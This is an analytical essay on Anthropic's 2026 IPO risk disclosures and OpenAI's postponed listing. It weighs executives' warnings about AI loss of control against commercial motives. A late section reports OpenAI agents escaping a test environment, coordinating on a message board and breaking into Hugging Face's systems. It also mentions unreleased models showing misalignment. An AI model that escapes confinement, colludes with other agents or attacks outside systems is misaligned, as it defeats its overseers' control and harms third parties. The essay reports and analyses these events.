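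Anthropic's June paper raised the worry that faults could grow as models build their successors, and these passages describe that worry as a business risk. Anthropic added that the harm from a catastrophic AI accident might exceed what any single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, could cover.

Anthropic also conceded that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes its warning that AI's contribution to research could push progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In the business part of the prospectus, however, Anthropic plans to pursue the same kind of research. Mowshowitz concluded from the document that Anthropic's core strategy was "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company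 expected to lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this.

Investors therefore learned both that self-improving AI might outpace Anthropic's safeguards and that Anthropic had to pursue it. Max Tegmark, who campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, called this hypocrisy. According to DMNews, he said that AI leaders warned the public about uncontrollable self-improving systems while boasting to investors that such systems were their competitive advantage. Tegmark describes the two messages fairly, but the mandatory warnings also make it harder to accuse Anthropic of hiding the danger from investors.

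### Ninety pages of risk

News reports emphasized the length of Anthropic's risk factors, usually by comparing them with those of SpaceX. Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI, had gone public earlier in the year. TechSpot's figures come from the draft that Reuters saw, and Ortutay's come from the public filing.

| Document | Pages of risk factors | Total pages | Share |
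|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft (TechSpot) | about 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic's public filing (Ortutay) | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX's prospectus (TechSpot) | about 38 | 277 | 14% |

TechSpot counted only the main body of each prospectus, so its total for Anthropic is not directly comparable with Ortutay's. On either count, Anthropic gave risk about twice as large a share of its prospectus as SpaceX did. Anthropic's draft also has more pages on risk than the 48 that describe its business.

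Page counts are a crude measure because Anthropic's 93 pages cover AI that resists its operators along with shortages of computing power, opposition to data centres, reliance on a few large customers and the possible loss of key staff. Lawyers also repeat themselves in such documents, as Mowshowitz complained.

The comparison shows that neither the law nor a chief executive's public alarm about AI automatically leads to 90 pages of risk factors. SpaceX and Anthropic wrote under the same rules, and both have chief executives who have warned loudly about AI. According to Axios, Musk has put the risk of catastrophe as high as 20%, which is within the range Amodei has given. However, SpaceX had less reason to write at length about AI because it also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, and the page counts do not measure how strongly it warned about AI.

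### The prospectus beside Amodei's essays

Amodei's essays from September and November are a better comparison, because they come from the same company in the same months and no law required him to write them.

| Subject | Prospectus | Amodei's essays |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worried | People inside and outside Anthropic have raised concerns | "It's my worry" (September) |
| When | When systems become "sufficiently advanced" | A swarm of agents could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months (September) |
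| AI that improves itself | The core business plan, by Mowshowitz's reading | Developers must pursue it "very carefully, if at all" (September); the law should set speed limits (November) |
| Slowing down | Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators, but the rest needs the whole industry | "We must slow the pace" (September); Anthropic delays a model by at least six weeks (November) |

The prospectus is milder than what Amodei wrote. Mowshowitz noted that it mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, and he thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic can write "concerns have been raised" without saying that anyone there shares them, whereas Amodei wrote in the first person and gave a date.

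Legal drafting does not fully explain the difference in tone. A lawyer would strike "it's my worry" from any prospectus, but the same difference appeared in the funding announcements of 2025 and 2026, which did not have to be written like legal documents. Anthropic's tone seems to depend on its audience, even though its chief executive still speaks publicly about the risks. This supports a modest version of the commercial explanation, in which an approaching share sale changes where a company puts its warnings and how it words them.

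### The first weeks of trading

On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, calls the listing the largest IPO on record.

Other reports give larger sums because they include more of the money raised. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026) puts the IPO at $93.5 billion, which matches the $81.3 billion plus the extra 15% that an IPO's banks usually have an option to buy. The total in Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026) must also include money raised outside the main offering.

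Amodei repeated his warning in a milder form at the Nasdaq opening bell. According to DMNews, he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. An executive who thought such talk lowered the share price would have had good reason to avoid it then.

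The next day the shares fell by as much as 12%, to $85.12. Technology shares were falling across the United States and Asia, and Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) describes Anthropic as a proxy for AI investments in general, so there is no reason to blame his remarks for the fall. *Fortune* later reported that the price had dropped below $83 within a week of the listing and stood about 45% above it by 4 December.

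### The delay announced in November

Eleven days after the listing, during the 25-day quiet period, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In it, he proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and a wider power to pace the most advanced AI. That power would let the government block the training or release of a model whose capabilities had outgrown its developer's safety measures.

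He also announced two steps that Anthropic would take on its own. It had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the CEO considered this delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. The law he outlined would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

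The delay is better evidence than the rhetoric in either essay, because Anthropic chose it and idle time costs money. It also goes further than the prospectus had suggested a month earlier. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic would not slow down alone. It is unclear whether Anthropic had already decided on the delay when it sold the shares.

In other respects the second essay is gentler than the first. Amodei wrote that good choices could make the risks "very small", and objected to people who imagine AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He named loss of control and explained what it depends on, including how well developers can see what a model is doing, but gave no new date for a catastrophe. He had held the underlying view for years, and the essay asks governments for more than the September one did, although a suspicious reader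 could attribute the softer messaging to his now having public shareholders.

Investors appear to have reacted well to the delay of Anthropic's next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares jumped. If investors feared caution, the delay should have pushed the price down.

One day's trading is weak evidence, partly because the expected effect was so small. Suppose a six-week delay moved all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks and changed nothing else. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the company would lose

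1 − 1.10^(−6/52) ≈ 1.1%

of its value. The shares had moved ten times as far on their second day for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic. A delay would cost much more if customers moved to OpenAI in the meantime and stayed there, and investors evidently did not expect that. They may also have taken the precautions as a sign that the next model was unusually powerful, in which case caution worked as advertising.

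### Whether the warnings cost anything

Investors may appear to have ignored the warnings, and DMNews comes close to saying so in its headline, which notes that people bought $81 billion of shares "anyway". Everyone who followed the IPO had heard the sentence about existential risk, and the shares still traded above their offer price on the first day.

The warning was already public, however, when the banks set the price at $83. Amodei had been giving his odds of catastrophe for years, and Reuters had reported on the draft in September. Any discount for such talk would already be in that price, so the first-day rise shows only that the banks could have charged more.

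The warnings could also have lowered the offer price a lot without anyone noticing. A 10% discount would have cost Anthropic about $9 billion in the main offering. But its run-rate revenue had grown ninefold since the start of the year, and nobody can say what shares in a company growing that fast would have fetched without the warnings. In September Axios wrote that the IPO could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and the first day's closing price put it at roughly $1.75 trillion. Anthropic's slower third quarter and the general fall in technology shares are the more obvious causes of the gap, though nervousness about risk might have contributed.

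Anthropic's IPO filing is evidence that the company expected its position on AI safety to do it some harm. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* that the company told investors this position might expose it to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It also listed Amodei's reputation as a risk, and said that the dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, whoever won in court. Lawyers would include such warnings even if the company had lost no sales. But the Pentagon dispute was real, Sacks did call for the IPO to be halted, and Senator Elizabeth Warren did write to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny before they reached public markets.

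All of these costs come from politics, and none of those documents describes an investor who refused to buy because of talk about extinction. The closest thing to a forecast that investors would be put off came in June, when Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must weigh humanity's long-term benefit against their returns. Amodei could not remove that objection by changing his tone, because it concerns a legal duty.

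A more sceptical reading is that the prospectus is legal protection and reveals little about what anyone believes. The State of AI argues persuasively that talking about existential risk used to carry unusually little downside for Anthropic, because it set the company apart from competitors, but that Anthropic can be held liable for the same statements in a prospectus. Liability accounts for much of the wording. US courts have found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised, which helps explain why Anthropic admitted that people "have been" getting round its safeguards, not just that they might.

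Anthropic's lawyers also had little choice but to include the warning. Hubinger had already told millions of people that extinction within a decade was more than 10% likely, so leaving the subject out of the prospectus would have invited a lawsuit. Companies whose executives have said less have less to disclose, which gives executives a slight legal incentive to stop warning well before an IPO. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats the disclosure as a precedent. Once other AI companies copy the sentence to protect themselves, it will be even weaker evidence of what their executives believe.

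But legal protection cannot explain the six-week delay or the September essay, which increased Anthropic's exposure. The prospectus is poor evidence of sincerity. The best evidence against the commercial explanation in this case is what Amodei wrote and did when the law would have let him stay silent.

Amodei was also unusually safe from shareholders. Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the board. Public investors cannot remove Amodei over his essays, so he may have written more freely than a chief executive they could dismiss. They can only sell their shares, which would hurt employees who own shares and make it more expensive to raise money later. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, so it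 did not urgently need money, but it had also committed to about $800 billion in computing spending.

Pressure from the stock market may also take longer than a few weeks to build. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes a scenario in which OpenAI releases a stronger product, analysts decide that Anthropic has become slow and too safe, and investors complain during quarterly earnings calls. When Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic had not yet held an earnings call as a listed company.

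## OpenAI's postponed listing and Altman's renewed warnings

OpenAI postponed its share sale while Anthropic was preparing its own. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei called for a slowdown, *Fortune* published an interview in which Altman ruled out an IPO that year, citing safety. By then he was warning about loss of control more plainly than he had in years. This is roughly what we would expect after a postponement if an approaching share sale keeps an executive quiet, but Altman's warnings started before the announcement, and OpenAI had other reasons to wait.

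### From "0%" to a confidential filing

Altman had never sounded keen to run a listed company. Shin (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* that he didn't plan to list OpenAI at the time because he might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would disagree with.

Altman was less definite about a listing after OpenAI's conversion in October 2025. The next month he said, "I assume it will happen someday", but that he had no date in mind, Fortune (2025) reported. In December a podcaster asked whether he was excited to be chief executive of a public company, and he answered "0%". Rogelberg (2025), in *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*, also quotes him as saying in the same answer that OpenAI needed lots of capital and would at some point have too many shareholders to stay private. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, was reportedly already aiming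 for a 2027 listing.

On 8 June 2026, the day OpenAI announced its confidential filing, Altman told staff on Slack that he expected a listing "within the next year", according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026). He added that the faster AI seemed to be approaching the point where it could build its own successors, the better it might be to stay private, because "technology and the world may change in surprising ways". PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* adds that he thought the cost of computing might bring the listing forward. In its public statement, quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI expects to go public within the next year the Information reports*, OpenAI mentioned plans that were "likely easier as a private company".

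The Slack message is the earliest known link between OpenAI's IPO date and self-improving AI. But the quoted parts contain no claim that such AI is dangerous. A chief executive who simply expected such AI to make the company far more valuable would also prefer to sell shares later.

Less than three weeks afterwards, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027, for financial reasons rather than safety ones. According to Quartz's summary of the report, advisers offered Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at a valuation of $1 trillion and listing sooner at a lower one, and he called any reduction a nonstarter. The advisers were worried about volatile technology shares, particularly SpaceX's, which had fallen from $202 to $153 in a week.

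### The Astra pause and the summer's warnings

In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei later cited the incident in his call for a slowdown. In late July, employees of several AI companies asked for slower development, and Altman was among the industry leaders who said they supported "pacing", according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

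On 18 August OpenAI delayed releasing Astra, its next flagship model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its preparedness framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It also stopped a major training run. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Altman as saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and calls the pause "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

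OpenAI may not have given up much. It launched Astra on 3 September, a little over two weeks after announcing the delay. It was also rewriting the framework whose threshold had triggered the delay, on the grounds that most of the text dated from 2023, when the dangers were still theoretical. That is a fair reason to revise safety rules, but doing so just as they delayed a product invites some suspicion. Still, Helen Toner, whom Altman had berated in 2023 when she was on OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign.

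Heath (2026) interviewed Altman and other OpenAI leaders that month for TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*. Altman complained about a "caricature" of him as "a YOLO CEO" who cared only about revenue, and said he had been very consistent for ten years. ThePrint's *Sam Altman totally gets it* (2026) quotes the interview at length. In it he says, "We can't have a loss of control to AI", and that OpenAI had always promised to put this "ahead of profits or revenue or anything else". He may have been consistent in private, but his public statements were not, as a comparison of his 2015 blog post with *The Gentle Singularity* shows.

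Altman only partly returned to his tone of 2015. In a podcast released three days before the TIME interview, he said he worried that AI could escape human control, but also that people would be so frightened by this that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) took this as a dig at Amodei.

On 2 September, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* also quotes him saying "I don't want to go too doomer here" and describing OpenAI as "pragmatic centrists". The interview took place the day before Astra's launch, so his warning about the technology's power also advertised the product. He began the interview by promising "much, much,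 much more capable models", and at a preview for important customers he had called Astra "very AGI-like".

Even so, Altman's statements have changed a lot. As late as October 2025, at the live recording of the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he said he was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover.

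| Subject | Altman in 2024 and 2025 | Altman in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that escapes its confinement | A "theatrical risk" (March 2024) | "We're in a different league now" (September, about Hugging Face) |
| Living through rapid progress | "Impressive but manageable" (June 2025) | "Sobering for everybody" (September) |
| Slowing down | Somebody else would move if OpenAI did not (July 2025) | Progress on alignment and safety will set OpenAI's pace (September) |
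| Loss of control | Worries him less than misuse (July 2025) | One of two ways AI could go "really wrong" (November) |

### The decision against a 2026 IPO

Altman discussed the timing of OpenAI's listing with *Fortune* on Friday 11 September, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. "I would say not 2026," he said, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public "given everything happening with safety". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also said society had to come to terms with the models "at each level of capability", and that OpenAI was happy to delay. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes his view that everybody should accept that nobody may take actions that "risk losing control of the future to AI".

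Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, reported that Altman said in the same interview that he did not think OpenAI could "push much further on capabilities" without making more progress on alignment and on understanding what a model is doing. He hinted at an agreement with competitors, and he had already told staff that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work. According to Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, he also said that a 10% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable and that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he had to stop development altogether.

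Amodei published his own call for a slowdown the next day, and Altman backed it (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026).

Altman's announcement also put his main competitor in an awkward position. Berkowitz and Phifer wrote that the next move was Amodei's, and Barmann (2026), in *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising Fears About AI*, predicted that Anthropic would very likely pause its listing too, but Anthropic went ahead. If Altman's reasoning was right, Amodei was selling shares at a bad time. Altman may have enjoyed that implication, but no report shows that he intended it.

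### Limits on how capable AI may become

Altman kept warning about AI through the autumn, but he qualified his warnings. In October he argued that the world would have to accept some "bad things" from AI but should not accept "catastrophic risks", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. In November he told the podcaster Raj Shamani that people might "intentionally or accidentally" hand control of the future to far more capable systems and be unable to get it back. He also described a second disaster, in which one person, company or country becomes far too powerful. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* notes that he spends much of his time pushing back against doomsayers and remains an optimist.

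On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported the plan in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get". The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

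Such a limit needs a number. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of N words and gives a probability p₁ to the first word that actually appears, p₂ to the second, and so on. Its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N).

A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were picking at random from eight words each time. Better models have lower scores. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and does not depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as intelligence.

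A limit on perplexity would also miss improvements from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks and need not make them better at predicting text. A model could therefore become much more dangerous with no change in its perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made this objection four days later in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", and argued that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. He still offered to work with OpenAI on the idea.

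Using perplexity as the measure may suit OpenAI. Models learn to predict text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Altman admitted to TIME in August that on pretraining "we fell behind where we wanted to be", according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). If OpenAI was still behind in November, a limit on perplexity would have stopped its competitors first. This is speculation about motive, and a binding limit would eventually stop OpenAI too.

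### Whether postponing the IPO freed Altman to speak

One explanation for Altman's renewed warnings is that he could say what he thought once he no longer had to sell shares to the public. Some of his remarks support this. He told *Fortune* that he was glad to deal with the safety problems "as a private company", and that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

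But Altman was talking about the freedom to act, for example by stopping a training run. Public shareholders would object to lost revenue much more readily than to an interview. He had also made a similar argument in 2023, and OpenAI had still removed its profit caps and prepared to list since then.

The dates are a bigger difficulty. Altman and Pachocki called for the ability to slow frontier development on the day OpenAI announced its filing. The support for pacing, the Astra pause, the TIME interview and the "sobering" interview all came before 11 September. Altman gave both interviews while OpenAI's confidential application was under way, when lawyers normally want executives to say as little as possible.

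This explanation could account for the warnings of July, August and early September if the turning point were late June, when OpenAI began to lean towards listing in 2027. It would still not account for the June paper or Altman's statement in April that fear of AI was justified. OpenAI was also only leaning towards the later date, and in mid-August Axios still described both companies as preparing for IPOs.

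Altman also still needed investors. OpenAI was raising private money when he endorsed a slowdown in September and when he warned Shamani's listeners in November. Investors in a private round are fewer and better informed than those in an IPO, but they could have declined to invest just as easily. The commercial pressure therefore changed less in September than the headlines suggested, which makes the episode a poor test of what happens when that pressure lifts. If OpenAI lists in 2027, Altman's statements in the months before will be more informative.

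### The financial reasons to wait

Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, pointed out that the delay was not news, since OpenAI had been talking about 2027 for months. The company had by then given at least three reasons for the delay: its readiness, its valuation and now safety. Stan added that this did not make the safety explanation untrue. Friar was reportedly already aiming for 2027 in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI then brought its plans forward to autumn 2026 before returning to roughly its original date.

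OpenAI had good financial reasons to postpone its listing. According to Quartz, it lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion. Its costs were $34 billion, about $21 billion more than its revenue, so nearly half of the loss must have come from items outside its ordinary operations. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* reported that the number of ChatGPT users had stalled at about 900 million, short of the billion OpenAI had expected. In August OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $40 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. Listing in the same season as Anthropic would have invited an unflattering comparison with a larger and faster-growing competitor.

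The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* had already suggested in June that OpenAI's finances were the real reason for caution and that Altman "frames the delay differently, of course".

The $1 trillion target is a weaker reason than it appears. Suppose OpenAI had wanted to raise $80 billion (an invented figure). At a value of $1 trillion before the sale, the new shareholders would have owned 80 ÷ 1,080, or 7.4% of the company. At $852 billion, the valuation at which investors had bought in March, they would have owned 80 ÷ 932, or 8.6%. Accepting the lower price would therefore have cost the existing owners another 1.2% of the company. That stake would have been worth perhaps $11 billion, a large sum but hardly enough to decide the future of a firm that needed to pay for $600 billion of infrastructure. A public slump like SpaceX's would have been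 a more serious worry.

By the autumn, private investors were valuing OpenAI well above the figure Altman had insisted on in June. Public investors might have paid less, but OpenAI could no longer cite its valuation as an obvious reason to delay listing.

Altman was also evidently willing to disappoint SoftBank, a very large investor, by delaying the listing, although the commercial explanation implies that he would try to please such investors. SoftBank's shares fell by 12% to 13% the day after the June report. It had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI, partly with a $40 billion bridge loan due in March 2027. A listing would have given its stake a market price and made the stake easier to borrow against or sell.

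In December a *Fortune* headline described OpenAI's revenue growth rate as "reportedly stagnating". The headline is weak evidence about September, because revenue grew quickly in the third quarter and the business looked strong when Altman made his announcement. Still, a company that listed in November and reported slower growth in its first results would have started badly on the stock market, and OpenAI's finance staff could see the trend before anyone else.

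Money explains the date of the IPO rather well, but it does much less to explain the warnings. Friar's "when we are ready" would have been a respectable excuse for the delay. If Altman only wanted an excuse, he did not need to volunteer that his unreleased models were misaligned, or stop a training run, and both could have frightened the private investors he was courting. Safety may have been a convenient reason for a decision that OpenAI had nearly made already, and Altman may also have believed the reason he gave.

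### The escape Altman had once called theatrical

Something close to the escape that Altman had dismissed in 2024 happened to his company in July 2026. *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026) quotes the agents' logs, which show them discovering one another on a shared message board ("They are a collective!") before they joined forces against Hugging Face. Altman compared the incident to "a sci-fi story".

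Altman told Shontell that he had been surprised, and that the incident had led to the "biggest single redirection" in OpenAI's safeguards and policy. According to later reports, models had turned up on a dozen other websites. "It's all bad," he said, though he resisted calling it a total loss of control. He also said that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, sooner than he expected, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

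This explanation fits the dates best. His warnings became more concrete after the attack, and OpenAI paused Astra after finding a specific danger in a particular model. He had also told Fridman that he might worry more about loss of control again, so he was not reversing a firm prediction.

The explanation that the attack sincerely changed Altman's mind has two problems. First, the June paper and the Slack message came before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the attack cannot have started the change. Progress towards self-improving AI might have, since both documents discuss it. Second, Altman has given different accounts. On 2 September he told Axios not to read too much into Hugging Face as a single incident and pointed to rapid progress in general. Nine days later he was calling it a wake-up call. He denied to TIME that he had changed at all. If he had sincerely changed his mind, he would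 have found it easier to say so, as he did about jobs in May.

If better models did make Altman more worried in 2026, his softer talk in 2024 and 2025 could also have been honest, because the weaker models of those years may have worried him less.

### A frightened public and a worried staff

Altman may also have spoken up because silence had become embarrassing. Coxon and Hubinger had already brought the fear of extinction to millions of readers before *Fortune* interviewed him. Shontell had arranged the interview weeks earlier, so he was not rushing to answer Coxon. But Shontell was certain to ask about extinction, and he could hardly have replied with the optimism of *The Gentle Singularity*.

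Coxon's letter, as Barmann quotes it, contains one of the few direct accusations that executives soften their public statements. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, wrote that many executives, along with senior researchers, "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting in private that they were afraid. He attributes this to a wish to seem reasonable and does not mention customers or shareholders in that passage. If he is right, the alarm of September 2026 would have led executives to speak more openly on its own, because it made expressing fear seem reasonable.

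People within OpenAI were also raising the alarm. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that week and wrote of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already published a memo about AI agents that no one owns or can shut down. With colleagues writing publicly about these dangers, Altman would have looked uninformed or evasive if he had sounded calm.

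Public alarm cannot explain everything, since OpenAI paused Astra three weeks before Coxon's letter. But researchers had been uneasy for longer. By August OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had led safety or alignment work. Denise Dresser, who had promised staff in April that a positive message would win, had also left. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without the pause. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom are afraid of what they are building, and losing them is expensive. An executive who warns about AI to keep them is therefore also responding to commercial pressure, in this case from his own employees.
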